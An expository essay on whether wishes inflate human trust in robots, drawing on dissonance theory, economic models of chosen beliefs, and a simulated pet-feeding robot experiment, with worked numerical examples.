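# Motivated belief revision and overtrust in robots

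## What overtrust is and how a wish could feed it

Overtrust in a robot is trust that exceeds what the robot can do. It can come from a long run of good experience, a humanlike appearance or a vague idea of how the machine works, and it may also come from a wish. Suppose a traveller on a four-week holiday has left her cat at home with a feeding robot. Every day she can either join a safari outing, which she would much prefer, or make a dull car trip to a village where she can find out whether the cat has eaten. Each outing puts the cat at risk if the robot sometimes fails, so it is convenient for her to believe that it never does. Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, based a simulated choice on this story and suggested, when discussing the results, that people in her position might adjust their beliefs to suit their preference for the outing.

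Such a shift would be motivated belief revision, which is a change of belief that comes from what a person would like to be true or would like to do, and that goes beyond what the evidence warrants. If a traveller knows that the robot has served twenty meals without a fault, some confidence in it is warranted, and only her confidence beyond that level is motivated.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

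Much of the vocabulary comes from older research on automation in cockpits and factories. In their 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an ..." when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent can be a machine or another person. The traveller's situation is uncertain because she cannot see the food bowl, and she is vulnerable because she could lose her cat. Someone who watches everything a robot does and loses nothing if it fails does not need to trust it.

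A person relies on a robot by letting it act, following it, or leaving it unchecked. Lee and See write that "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior", and they place both in a sequence taken from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Beliefs about a machine shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to an act if circumstances allow.

Perceived reliability comes first in that sequence. It is how likely a person thinks the robot is to do its task correctly, say 97 times in 100. In Lee and See's account, trust also depends on what people know about how a machine works and why its designers built it, so someone may expect a robot to succeed almost every time and still feel uneasy about it. Perceived reliability is more useful than trust in general for studying wishes because researchers can count a robot's failures and compare the count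 with what people believe.

Trust in a robot is calibrated when it matches what the robot can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the robot's capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. Lee and See illustrate overtrust with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of distrust is operators in some paper mills who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. A person can also be right about a machine overall but wrong about one of its functions. If a cat-feeding robot handles dry food well but jams on wet food, an owner with a roughly accurate idea of its average reliability will still overtrust it with wet food.

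*Overtrusting robots*, a research agenda for the field by Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, quotes a definition of overtrust from Wagner and colleagues. By that definition, a person overtrusts a robot when they misunderstand the risk of an action because they underestimate the loss that would follow if the robot failed, the chance that it will fail, or both. The traveller might think that the robot jams once a year when it jams once a month, or she might know how often it jams but think that a cat can easily go a week without food. A wish could affect either estimate. The paper also reports an example from Wagner's group that comes close to describing a motive. Parents whose child uses a powered exoskeleton may be too emotionally invested to assess its risks properly. This worry is plausible, but neither group presents it as a measured effect.

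Overtrust overlaps with complacency and automation bias. Complacency is a lack of vigilance, as when an operator stops looking at the gauges. Aroyo and colleagues describe automation bias as the tendency to think technology is more capable than it is. They separate overtrust from complacency because a person who overtrusts actively assumes the system can do more than it can, while a complacent person has only stopped paying attention. The difference is hard to observe, since neither person checks the system.

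### From a wish to a belief

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with one's own conduct. The psychologist Leon Festinger set out the theory in 1957. People can relieve the discomfort by changing what they do or what they believe, and the belief is often easier to change. Ullrich and colleagues give the example of a smoker who does not want to stop and who moves from believing that smoking is unhealthy to thinking that nobody has ever fully proved it. The traveller might similarly reason, "I am going on the outing, and I would not endanger my cat, so the robot must be safe."

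Motivated reasoning is reasoning toward a conclusion one already wants, by scrutinising evidence against it more strictly than evidence for it. Ullrich and colleagues describe a mother who believes unboiled tap water is safe for baby food because she raised four children and they all survived. Four children are too few to show whether she is right or was lucky, but if she finds boiling water a nuisance, she has a reason not to look for more evidence. People can also protect a comfortable belief by avoiding information altogether. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, cites evidence that individuals may avoid information about what sharing their data could lead to when that knowledge would be uncomfortable. Skipping the check on the robot could be similar, though avoiding bad news preserves a belief and does not by itself strengthen it.

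In wishful thinking, a person judges an outcome more likely because they want it, or less likely because they fear it. Someone who has planned a picnic for Saturday reads a forecast of 40 per cent rain and feels that it will probably stay dry. Wishful thinking differs from dissonance in principle because it requires no conflict with the person's own conduct. If a neighbour had decided on the traveller's behalf that nobody would check the robot, the traveller would have no choice of her own to justify, but she would still want the cat to be fed. Ullrich and colleagues suspect that wishful thinking is strongest where people see no alternative to a technology. They add that it can also reduce dissonance, so the two may be hard to separate in practice. They propose dissonance and wishful thinking as possible explanations after the fact, and their experiment tested neither.

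### Why reliance does not reveal belief

In a made-up example, Ana and Beth each own a robot that waters the plants while they are at work. Each could drive home at lunchtime to check that it has. The drive is a checking cost, meaning the time, effort, money or lost pleasure it takes to verify or replace the robot's work. Each would pay up to 10 euros to avoid the drive. Replacing the plants would cost 100 euros, and a check would always save them. Each robot actually fails on 5 days in 100.

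Ana thinks the robot is perfect, so she sees no point in driving home to check on it. Beth correctly thinks it fails on 5 days in 100. Her expected loss from not checking is 5 per cent of 100 euros, or 5 euros, and she won't spend 10 euros to avoid it, so she stays at work too. An observer who saw only their behaviour could not tell that Ana overtrusts the robot while Beth judges it accurately.

In general, a person who weighs the matter this way checks when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the perceived chance of failure, *L* the loss and *c* the checking cost. An observer who sees someone skip the check learns at most that *p* is no greater than *c* divided by *L*, here 10 per cent, and only if *c* and *L* are known. If the checking cost falls to 2 euros, Beth drives home to check, because her expected loss is 5 euros, but Ana still does not. If the cost rises to 10 euros again,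 Beth stops checking. Her reliance changes both times, although her belief stays the same. A drop in checking when checks become more expensive is therefore what one should expect even from people with no motivated beliefs.

In economics, observed choices may fit many combinations of preferences and expectations, so Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, recommends asking people directly for their expectations, as probabilities. Lee and See similarly note that operators may trust a machine and intend to use it, yet lack the time to engage it or find that the effort outweighs the benefit. *Trust Us* compares the two definitions of trust that AI researchers cite most. In its account, a person weighs the trust they feel against the risk they perceive, and only then forms an intention to rely on the system.

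Measurements support the distinction between trusting advice and following it. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) asked about 300 people to predict from student records who would graduate and who would drop out. A simulated AI adviser (software, not a robot) gave a recommendation on each of 15 cases and was wrong on four. Participants who reported more trust in a questionnaire did follow the advice more often, but the correlation was only 0.25, so reported trust accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in how often people agreed with the adviser. Part of the reason is that participants who would have reached the same answer alone could agree with the advice without trusting it. The stakes were imaginary, and the risk of a real loss might strengthen or weaken the correlation. Aroyo and colleagues cite an experiment by Salem and colleagues in which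 a physical robot's erratic behaviour made it seem less reliable but had no effect on people's willingness to do what it asked.

Ullrich and colleagues set this distinction aside and use the word overtrust for any case in which a person "seemingly trusts" or at least uses a system beyond its capabilities. They concede that habit or mindless behaviour could produce the same act, and they call it a rather academic question whether the cause is trust, altered belief or wishful thinking. This is a reasonable position for an engineer who wants to prevent an accident, because the harm is the same whatever the cause. It is less reasonable once the engineer has to choose a remedy. Making the check easier would change what Beth does but not what Ana does, because Ana sees nothing to check for. The broad definition also doesn't help to establish whether wishes change beliefs, because it counts the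 act as the belief.

### What a study has to show

A study can show motivated belief revision only if the motive varies, the evidence about the robot stays the same, and the researchers measure the belief itself.

A high opinion of a robot can have many causes, so researchers need to compare people whose motives differ. They might make checking the robot tedious for some participants and effortless for others, or pay some of them a bonus if the robot succeeds. They should assign these treatments at random, because people who dislike checking may also have different experience with machines, which would confound the comparison. Irlenbusch describes this kind of control as the main strength of economic experiments, which can vary incentives and information and separate beliefs from preferences.

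Holding the evidence constant is hard. People who skip checks see fewer results than people who make them, so two groups that start with the same information soon have different information, and their beliefs may diverge for that reason alone. The difficulty of checking can also affect what people infer about the robot. If a manufacturer makes its robot awkward to inspect, an owner may reasonably infer that it seldom needs inspection. An experimenter can address both problems by showing everyone the same record of successes and failures before asking for a judgement, and by telling participants that the difficulty of checking was set at random.

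The most direct way to measure the belief is to ask people for the probability that the robot will do the next task correctly. A trust questionnaire is less precise. The one that Spillner and colleagues used has a section on perceived reliability but combines it with other things, such as perceived technical competence. Even answers to a plain probability question may be insincere, because a person who has just skipped a check may call the robot reliable to look sensible. A rewarded belief report reduces that temptation. Researchers ask people to state a probability and pay them under a rule that makes honest answers earn the most.

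One such rule starts from a prize of 1 euro and deducts the square of the error. A participant who states the probability *q* receives 1 − (1 − *q*)² euros if the robot succeeds and 1 − *q*² euros if it fails. If she believes the chance of success is 80 per cent and says so, she will receive 84 cents on average, compared with 80 cents if she claims to be certain. She therefore has a reason not to exaggerate, provided she understands the rule and cares about the average payment. If people with a stronger motive still report higher probabilities on the same evidence, it is much less likely that they are just saying things they don't believe.

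Even a study that did all this would not have shown overtrust, which also depends on the robot's true reliability. Suppose a robot succeeds 90 times in 100 and a wary owner estimates 60. If her wish to avoid a tedious check raises her estimate to 80, her belief has changed for a bad reason but moved closer to the truth. An owner who started at 75 would reach 95 with the same 20-point rise, and would then overtrust the robot.

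## Theory: why avoiding a check might change a belief

The traveller who goes on a safari outing instead of checking her feeding robot has two conflicting thoughts, "I am leaving the robot unchecked" and "it may fail, and my cat would go hungry". Psychologists and economists have both tried to explain how this conflict could raise her estimate of the robot's reliability. Psychologists propose that changing her belief relieves her discomfort, while economists propose that she weighs the comfort of believing in the robot against the harm that belief may lead to. Both accounts are called cognitive dissonance, but they lead to different predictions about what happens when the check becomes more of a nuisance.

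### From discomfort to belief

*Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959) summarises the part of Festinger's theory about people who act against their own opinion. Two thoughts are dissonant if one of them, taken alone, would lead you to expect the opposite of the other. Someone who thinks that a robot may let her cat starve would normally go and look, so that thought is dissonant with knowing that she didn't go. A thought that gives her a reason for not going, such as "The trip to the village takes all day", is consonant with what she did.

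Festinger and Carlsmith describe the total amount of dissonance as a function of *D* / (*D* + *C*), where *D* is the sum of the dissonances and *C* the sum of the consonances. Suppose the thought of a hungry cat has a weight of 6. If the trip would take ten minutes, the traveller's excuse is poor and might have a weight of 2, so the ratio is 6/8, or 0.75. If the trip would take all day, her excuse might have a weight of 18, and the ratio falls to 6/24, or 0.25. The numbers illustrate only the direction of the effect, since nobody can weigh thoughts this precisely. A better excuse reduces the dissonance and weakens the pressure to change anything.

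She can relieve the discomfort in several ways. She can drive to the village after all, play down the harm by telling herself that cats cope well with a missed meal, or raise her belief in the robot until she stops worrying. She might also look for more reasons to go on the outing, or decide that the manufacturer is responsible for the cat. Only the third response raises the robot's perceived reliability, although playing down the harm also leads to overtrust.

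The theory does not specify how a person will relieve the discomfort, which makes it hard to refute. If the traveller's estimate of the robot stays the same, she may have relieved the discomfort in some other way. Festinger and Carlsmith thought it unlikely that their participants would exaggerate the value of their payment, since it is hard to convince oneself that a dollar is worth more than a dollar. This suggests that people most easily change beliefs that the facts do not settle. A traveller who has seen the robot work for only a week has a good deal of freedom in what to believe about its reliability, and probably less about a cat without food.

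### One dollar and twenty dollars

Festinger and Carlsmith tested the prediction about excuses with 71 male students at Stanford University. Each student spent half an hour putting spools on a tray and emptying it again, and another half hour turning 48 pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter told some students that his usual assistant was away, and paid them either one dollar or twenty to tell the next participant that the tasks had been fun. This participant secretly worked for the researchers. A control group did not talk to her.

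An interviewer who did not know which group each student belonged to then asked them to rate how enjoyable the tasks had been, from −5 to +5. The interview appeared to be part of a separate psychology department survey. The average rating was −0.45 in the control group, −0.05 in the twenty-dollar group and +1.35 in the one-dollar group. The students with less justification for lying had come to like the tasks more, as the theory predicted.

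The researchers also considered whether the one-dollar students had persuaded themselves by arguing harder. They recorded the conversations, and two people who did not know how much each student was paid rated the recordings. The twenty-dollar students scored slightly higher on all five ratings, so extra effort by the one-dollar students cannot explain the result.

The experiment was small, with 20 students left in each group after the researchers discarded the data of 11. Seven of the 11 were in the one-dollar group, including two who had told the woman that the tasks were boring and that they had been hired to say otherwise. Students who hated the tasks were probably the least willing to praise them for a dollar, so leaving them out may have raised that group's average. It is hard to know by how much, because four students were also excluded from the twenty-dollar group.

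An all-day trip would be like the twenty dollars. It explains why the traveller did not go, so she has little need to think better of the robot. A ten-minute trip is more like the single dollar, because it explains less and leaves her more need to do so. The comparison is loose, because the students rated how much they had enjoyed a task, whereas the traveller has to judge how likely the robot is to fail.

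### The replication in 39 laboratories

In experiments like this one, called induced compliance experiments, researchers get people to act against their opinion and then measure that opinion. Later versions mostly varied freedom of choice instead of payment. People who agree freely lack the excuse that they had to do it. Many of these studies had about 20 people per group and reported very large effects.

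Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested the idea on a much larger scale. They recruited 4,898 students in 39 laboratories in 19 countries and registered their design and main analyses in advance. They modeled their study on a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper, which had only ten people per group and found a difference of 2.4 standard deviations. Typical effects in social psychology are between 0.3 and 0.45 standard deviations.

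In most laboratories, students wrote arguments for raising tuition fees at their own university, believing a committee would read them. An experimenter reminded the high-choice group that taking part was voluntary and had them sign a form, but told the low-choice group to begin. A third group also had a free choice but instead proposed other topics for the committee to look into. All the students then rated the fee increase from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree).

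The students noticed the difference in freedom, rating their freedom to decline at 6.50 on a nine-point scale in the high-choice group and 4.44 in the low-choice group. Their opinions of the fees were nearly the same, averaging 2.60 with high choice and 2.66 with low choice. The 95 per cent confidence interval for this difference runs from −0.10 to 0.04 standard deviations, so any effect in the predicted direction is probably tiny. The result stayed the same when the researchers excluded people who had not followed the instructions, and it did not vary significantly between laboratories.

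Writing the arguments did have an effect. The group that wrote about other topics rated the fee increase 2.14, about a quarter of a standard deviation below the high-choice group. Both groups that argued for higher fees also reported more discomfort and inner conflict, which fits Festinger's original emphasis on inconsistency. But within the high-choice group, the students who felt most uncomfortable had the least favourable opinions of the increase, and the researchers found no evidence that discomfort had caused the shift. They are cautious about this result because they did not design the study to trace the role of feelings. They also point out that students who spend several minutes thinking of reasons for higher fees may simply persuade themselves.

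A weaker form of the theory survives, in which acting against one's opinion may be uncomfortable and move the opinion a little. The prediction that a free choice would move it more than an instruction failed. The traveller's case depends heavily on that prediction, since she composes no arguments for the robot and only has a free choice to justify. Her stakes are higher than those of a student writing a five-minute essay, which might make a difference. The replication also did not vary payment, so it did not directly test the one-dollar result, though both kinds of experiment assume that an outside excuse removes the need to change one's mind. The debate continues, and *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a commentary on the replication, reports that Pauer, Linner and Erb have called for broader methods and more attention to history.

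### Workers who choose what to believe

In 1982 the economists George Akerlof and William Dickens built a model of choice based on dissonance. Their main case is workers in dangerous industries. According to a summary by FEE, an American free-market foundation, workers accept a hazardous job because it pays well, then make themselves believe, because of dissonance, that it is not hazardous, and so do not buy safety equipment when it is available. Akerlof and Dickens used the model to justify government intervention in workplace safety.

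The argument needs three assumptions. A belief must be pleasant or unpleasant in itself, since otherwise nobody would want a false one. People must have some control over what they believe. And the belief must last, because if a worker saw the danger again as soon as someone offered him a helmet, he would buy it. The feeding robot example fits the same pattern. The traveller decides to rely on the robot, persuades herself that it is safe, and then sees no point in a check she could have made.

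Most people will doubt the second assumption. Econlib, an economics website, describes the agents in the model as fully rational people who choose their beliefs deliberately, but it is hard to imagine a logger deciding to believe that trees are harmless. Yang (2025) interprets the same paper less strictly, with people who choose risky industries gradually becoming desensitised to the danger. A belief can also change without any decision if a person forgets bad news faster than good news or pays little attention to the risk. The model may still work if people only behave as if they had weighed the comfort against the harm.

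Viscusi and O'Connor (1984) cite an earlier study by Viscusi in which workers' perceptions of risk rose with the actual risk in their industry. In a survey of 496 workers that Econlib's *Job Safety* describes, only 24 per cent considered their job dangerous in industries with five or fewer disabling injuries per million hours worked, and the proportion was higher where injuries were more common. These findings are evidence against complete denial, but workers in every industry could still underestimate their risk. Loggers, for example, could know that their work is more dangerous than sewing and still think it is safer than it is.

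### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers and simplifies the idea behind the Akerlof and Dickens model. A robot waters an owner's seedlings, which are worth *L* = 50 euros. Each day it has a *p* = 0.05 chance of failing, which would kill the seedlings. A check costs *c* and always prevents the loss. The owner also dreads a failure, whether or not she checks. This dread is as bad for her as losing *f* = 20 euros times the failure chance she believes in. She can believe either the truth or that the robot never fails.

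If she is honest with herself and checks, she pays *c* for the check and *f* × *p* = 1 euro in dread. If she believes the robot is perfect, she feels no dread and sees no reason to check, but it still fails just as often, so she loses *p* × *L* = 2.50 euros on average. If she is honest but skips the check, she bears both the dread and the expected loss.

| Checking cost (euros) | Honest belief, checks | Honest belief, skips | Belief in a perfect robot, skips |
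|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 3.50 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 3.50 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 3.50 | 2.50 |

If checking costs 1 euro, honesty costs the owner 2 euros in total, which is less than the false belief costs her. If checking costs 2 euros, honesty costs 3 and the false belief costs less, even though the check is still worth making because it prevents an expected loss of 2.50. If checking costs 3 euros, the check is no longer worth making, and an honest owner would skip it too. The false belief then does not change what the owner does and only spares her the dread.

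In general, the owner is better off with the false belief when *c* is greater than *p* × (*L* − *f*), here 1.50 euros, and a check is worth making as long as *c* is below *p* × *L*, here 2.50 euros. The belief makes the owner skip a worthwhile check only when *c* is between these two values. The lower limit rises with the true chance of failure. If the robot failed on 10 days in 100, the limit would be 3 euros, and at a checking cost of 2 euros the owner would be better off accepting the truth. Owners should therefore be most tempted to deny the risk when a robot seldom fails.

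The argument depends largely on two assumptions, one of which is that the dread remains after the check. If checking removed it, honesty with a check would cost only *c*, and the false belief would be the better option only when *c* was above 2.50 euros. The belief would then do no harm, because the owner would have skipped the check anyway. It seems reasonable to assume that the traveller would still feel some dread after a check, because she cannot learn from checking the robot today whether it will work tomorrow.

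The other assumption is that the owner has only two beliefs to choose from. If she could choose any belief and the check cost 1 euro, she would settle on a failure chance of 2 per cent. That would worry her just enough to make her check, and her dread would be equivalent to losing only 40 cents. If the check cost 1.50 euros, she would need to believe in a failure chance of 3 per cent to keep checking, so a more expensive check would at first make her *less* confident in the robot. She would keep checking until the cost reached about 1.80 euros, when she would stop and believe that the robot was perfect.

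Schwardmann (2017), in *Motivated Health Risk Denial and Preventative Health Care Investments*, has a fuller model without this oddity, in which people can protect themselves against a disease or deny the risk. They can choose any belief about the risk, but they choose it before they know exactly how much trouble protection will be. Protection also lowers their dread. A person protects herself if the loss she expects protection to prevent is at least as large as its price plus the trouble it takes. Denial and protection are substitutes, because someone who has taken good precautions has little left to be anxious about. When the price of protection rises, people buy less of it because it is more expensive, and they also become more optimistic, which reduces their demand further.

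Schwardmann's equations can be applied to the seedlings, again as an illustration. Assume that the trouble of a check is equally likely to be worth any amount from 0 to 4 euros on a given day, that each check also carries a fixed fee, and that the owner gives anticipation a tenth of the weight of real outcomes. With no fee, the belief that suits her best is a failure chance of 4.7 per cent instead of the true 5, and she checks on 58 per cent of days, against 62.5 per cent for an owner who believes the true figure. A fee of 1 euro lowers her belief to 4.4 per cent and her checks to 31 per cent of days, against 37.5 per cent for the accurate owner. With a fee of 1.20 euros, she does best to believe that the robot never fails and never check it, while the accurate owner would still check on almost a third of days. A small increase in the cost of checking can therefore have a large effect if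 it leads someone to deny the risk completely.

Schwardmann cites some evidence of this sensitivity from poor countries. Two studies found that charging a small price instead of nothing cut take-up by 75 per cent for bed nets and 80 per cent for deworming medicine. Shortage of cash or impatience might also explain low demand, but Schwardmann argues that they generally make demand less responsive to price than denial does. He also cites Oster and colleagues, who found that among people at risk of Huntington disease, an inherited brain disorder, those at higher actual risk were less prone to denial. Both findings fit the model, but they concern health, not machines. Laboratory experiments on wishful thinking test more directly whether a wish can change a belief.

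### A better excuse or a higher price

The two theories make opposite predictions about the effect of inconvenience. For Festinger and Carlsmith, a long and tedious trip gives a traveller a good excuse for skipping it. She has little dissonance to relieve, so her belief in the robot should change less than if she had skipped a short trip. In the economic model, she has to make the trip to be honest. The more tedious it is, the more she gains by believing that the robot needs no check, so her belief should change more. A finding that tedious checks make people think more highly of a robot would therefore be evidence for the economic model and against Festinger and Carlsmith's theory, even though both are called dissonance theories.

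Ullrich and colleagues call their explanation dissonance, but the idea that people trust whatever is convenient is closer to the economic model. Under classical dissonance theory, people should feel the strongest need to justify themselves when the car trip was hardly a burden.

The theories are hard to compare because inconvenience also affects how many people skip the check. Suppose that 20 out of 100 owners skip an easy check, and each raises her estimate of the robot by 10 percentage points. When the check is tedious, 80 skip it, and each raises her estimate by only 5 points. Each owner who skips changes her belief less, as classical dissonance predicts. But the average rise across all 100 owners goes from 2 points to 4, which looks like support for the economic model.

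Comparing only the owners who skip would not solve this, since those who skip an easy check may have trusted the robot more from the start. Festinger and Carlsmith raised the same objection to an earlier study by Kelman, in which more people complied when the reward was larger. They avoided the problem by making a request that nearly everyone accepted at either payment. An equivalent robot experiment would need a check that almost everybody skips, whether it is short or long.

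Another way to distinguish the theories is to change how long people think a check takes after they have decided to skip it. Once people had decided against a single check, an experimenter could tell half of them that it would have taken twice as long as they thought. They would then have a better excuse for skipping it, so classical dissonance predicts that their beliefs would change less than those of the other half. The economic model predicts no difference, provided that no further checks are due, because the information comes too late to affect the decision.

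### Explanations that need no wish

People may skip checks and think highly of a robot simply because they have watched it succeed, without any motive to deceive themselves. For someone who starts with no idea of a machine's reliability, a common rule puts the chance of the next success at (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2) after *n* successes in a row. After 20 successes that is 21/22, or about 95 per cent. People can also come to overtrust a robot through ordinary learning if it has a lucky run. A robot that fails on one day in 20 has a 36 per cent chance of getting through 20 days without a fault, and an owner who has seen 60 faultless days from such a robot would reasonably think too highly of it. If learning is the whole explanation, a neighbour with no stake in the robot should reach the same estimate from the same record.

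A reasonable decision not to check, like Beth's with her plant-watering robot, requires no change of belief at all.

In the 1960s the psychologist Daryl Bem proposed self-perception theory as another explanation of the dissonance experiments. In his view, people often work out what they think by looking at what they do, much as an outsider would. A student paid one dollar to praise a dull task concludes that he must have enjoyed it, while a student paid twenty dollars concludes that he praised it for the money. The traveller might likewise think, "I didn't go and check, so I must trust the robot." This inference does not require any discomfort. An owner who skips a 1-euro check on her 50-euro seedlings could infer that she puts the chance of failure at 2 per cent or less. If the check cost 2 euros, she could infer only that she puts it at 4 per cent or less. Self-perception theory therefore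 predicts, as classical dissonance theory does, that a better excuse means less change in belief. As Vaidis and colleagues note, self-perception theory does not involve the discomfort and conflict that their participants reported.

Habit is another possibility. Ullrich and colleagues give the example of a driver who is so used to a red warning light that he no longer considers whether the car is safe. He might still give a sensible estimate of its safety if asked. They also suggest that people may follow an emergency robot partly because they can share the blame with it if things go badly. Similarly, an owner who would blame the robot if her cat starved can leave it alone without believing that it is reliable. This explanation overlaps with dissonance, since Vaidis and colleagues mention denial of responsibility as one way of dealing with dissonance, and an owner who has already shifted the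 blame has less need to change her estimate of the robot's reliability.

The table compares these rival accounts with the two motivated ones. "Belief" means perceived reliability, and the third column applies to cases where everyone has seen the same record of the robot's work.

| Explanation | Belief after skipping a check | Effect of a more costly check on belief | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|---|
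| Classical dissonance | Rises after a free choice | Smaller rise among those who skip | Discomfort comes first, and the rise is smaller if someone else made the decision |
| Chosen belief (Akerlof and Dickens) | Rises if comfort outweighs the likely harm | Larger rise | The rise shrinks when a mistake would cost more |
| Learning from successes | Rises only with new successes | None | An uninvolved observer gives the same estimate |
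| Reasonable decision not to check | Stays the same | None, though people check less | People check again once the cost falls below the loss they expect |
| Self-perception (Bem) | Rises, mostly where the person had no firm view | Smaller rise among those who skip | The rise occurs without discomfort |
| Habit | Stays the same | None | People go on skipping after the check becomes easy |
| Shifted responsibility | Stays the same | None | People skip more when they can blame the robot or its maker |

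Rewarding people for reporting their beliefs accurately would separate explanations in which belief stays the same from those in which it changes. Classical dissonance and self-perception are harder to tell apart because they make the same prediction about burdensome checks. They differ mainly in that dissonance theory expects people to feel uncomfortable before they change their minds. Researchers have begun to give dissonance questionnaires to people who work alongside robots, but the answers need careful interpretation. In the replication, students gave their opinion of the fees before reporting how they had felt while writing, so a change of opinion might already have eased the discomfort.

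## A simulated choice: the pet-feeding robot

The scenario of the traveller, the cat and the feeding robot comes from an experiment by Ullrich and colleagues on how trust in a robot grows with experience. The 110 participants were mostly students or people with an academic background, and their average age was about 26. They received course credit or shopping vouchers for taking part. Forty-four participated in a laboratory and 66 online, and the two settings gave similar results.

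Participants imagined themselves in the traveller's place for 28 days. Before the trip, each watched a short video of the robot preparing food and read several customer reviews. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups in a 2 × 2 design. The robot in the video either succeeded or failed, and the reviews were either enthusiastic or disappointed.

During the 28 days, participants who chose the safari saw pictures of the jungle and read interesting facts about it. Those who chose to check sat through an annoying video of a car trip and found out whether the robot had fed the cat. If it hadn't, relatives in another town could step in after an emergency call. The robot worked well until the fourth week, when it failed on three days in a row. Participants who went on safari on those days lost their cat.

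Participants found the safari tempting. Asked whether they liked it more than the car trip, they gave an average answer of 1.79 on a scale from 1 (agree) to 5 (disagree). They also rated their trust in the robot before the trip and after each week, using a scale by Schaefer that averages 14 items into a score from 0 to 10.

### Trust, checks and dead cats

Average trust rose from 5.0 before the trip to 7.2 after the first week, 7.5 after the second and 7.8 after the third, then fell to 3.4 after the failures in week four. The average number of checks fell from 3.2 in the first week to 2.6 in the second and 2.3 in the third, then rose to 2.6 in the fourth. Of the 110 participants, 64 (58.2 per cent) lost their cat.

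A bad demonstration had a large effect on trust at first. Before the trip, participants who had watched the robot fail rated their trust in it at 3.5, compared with 6.5 for those who had watched it succeed. After a week with the robot, the two groups' ratings were 6.8 and 7.6. The reviews mattered less. Initial ratings were 4.7 after bad reviews and 5.3 after good ones, and this difference soon disappeared. At the end, people who had read good reviews trusted the robot less than the others did (2.98 against 3.87), perhaps because they felt misled.

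Neither the video nor the reviews significantly changed how often people checked or how many cats died, so a three-point difference in initial trust had no clear effect on reliance. One likely reason is that most of the difference was gone after a week, while the choices continued for three more. The experiment was also too small to rule out a sizeable effect. Sixty-four per cent of participants lost their cat after a good demonstration and 52 per cent after a bad one. If the groups were about equal in size, the 95 per cent confidence interval for this difference is roughly −6 to +30 percentage points. The effect of the reviews on checking narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

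Ullrich and colleagues conclude that most participants came to overtrust the robot in both attitude and behaviour. The behaviour had a bad outcome for most of them, but it is less clear that the attitude was wrong. The robot fed the cat on 25 of the 28 days (89 per cent) and missed none until the fourth week. The trust score is an average of 14 ratings and cannot be compared with these success rates, so nobody can say at what score calibrated trust became overtrust.

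The researchers anticipate the complaint that their set-up was unfair because anybody would trust a machine after so many successes. They reply that real failures are also rare and happen to people who have had only good experiences, like a skier who crosses avalanche slopes many times without harm and then dies on one. This is a good defence of the scenario's realism, but it does not show that participants misjudged the odds, because a person can judge a small risk correctly and still be unlucky.

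### Learning from successful feedings

Ordinary learning could produce the same rise in trust. As a benchmark, someone who at first considers every success rate equally likely should, after *n* successes in a row, put the probability of another success at (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

The number of successes participants saw depends on what they learned on safari days. Ullrich and colleagues mention feeding results only as part of the check-day video, and describe the safari video as jungle pictures and facts, so participants on safari saw no feeding. The average participant made 8.1 checks in the first three weeks, and eight observed successes give an expected reliability of 9/10, or 90 per cent. Seeing all 21 feedings would give 22/23, or 95.7 per cent. If a check also revealed the results for the days since the last one, the figure would be somewhere in between.

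| Time of rating | Average trust (0–10) | Checks that week | Learner's estimate from checked days | Learner's estimate from all feedings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trip | 5.0 | none | 50% | 50% |
| After week 1 | 7.2 | 3.2 | 81% | 89% |
| After week 2 | 7.5 | 2.6 | 87% | 94% |
| After week 3 | 7.8 | 2.3 | 90% | 96% |

Trust and the learner's estimates both jump in the first week and then rise slowly. Only the shapes of the two curves can be compared, because a trust score of 7.8 does not mean a 78 per cent chance of success. Still, one would expect a similar shape from people who had no wish and simply noticed that the robot worked.

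Learning also accounts for the effect of the demonstration. If the video counts as one more observation, a learner who has seen the robot fail once starts with an estimate of 1/3, and one who has seen it succeed starts with 2/3. With the average number of checks, their estimates would be 68 and 84 per cent after the first week, and 82 and 91 per cent after the third. The gap shrinks from 33 percentage points to 16 and then to 9. The measured gap in trust was 3.0 points before the trip, 0.8 after one week and 0.9 after three. The match before the trip is partly luck, but a bad first impression should fade as good experience accumulates.

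The weak effect of the reviews also needs no special explanation, because people who have seen a robot succeed several times have good reason to discount a few strangers' opinions. Ullrich and colleagues suggest instead that people treat a robot like an acquaintance, judging it by their own experience with it rather than by its reputation. Both explanations fit the results.

Trust collapses more steeply in week four than the simple rule predicts. A learner who had seen eight successes and then three failures would still put the chance of success at 9/13, or 69 per cent. But a robot that fails at random on one day in ten has only a one in 1,000 chance of failing on three given days, so a sensible owner would conclude that it had broken down. Someone whose cat has just died may also prefer to blame the robot. The final ratings are therefore weak evidence of whether a wish had raised trust in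 the earlier weeks.

Unchecked days are more interesting, because participants gained almost no evidence on them. The cat's survival, which they might have inferred from hearing no bad news, is a weak test of a robot. One that failed at random on one day in five would have an 88 per cent chance of getting through 21 days without three failures in a row. Someone who checked it on eight days would have an 83 per cent chance of catching at least one failure.

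So if a participant's trust rose during a week of safaris, the rise went beyond the evidence. Wishful thinking or a lazy assumption that no news is good news could have caused it. The published averages combine people who checked often with people who hardly checked, so they don't show whether trust rose in this way.

### How many checks were enough?

The falling number of checks could indicate complacency, but judging that requires a standard for how often to check. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who study how people supervise machines, argued in 2000 that an operator is complacent only if they check less often than an ideal operator would. Even an ideal operator has other things to do and will miss some failures, so a missed failure doesn't prove complacency. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their objection that the word is used "to blame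 the operator for failure to detect signals" when poor design may be at fault.

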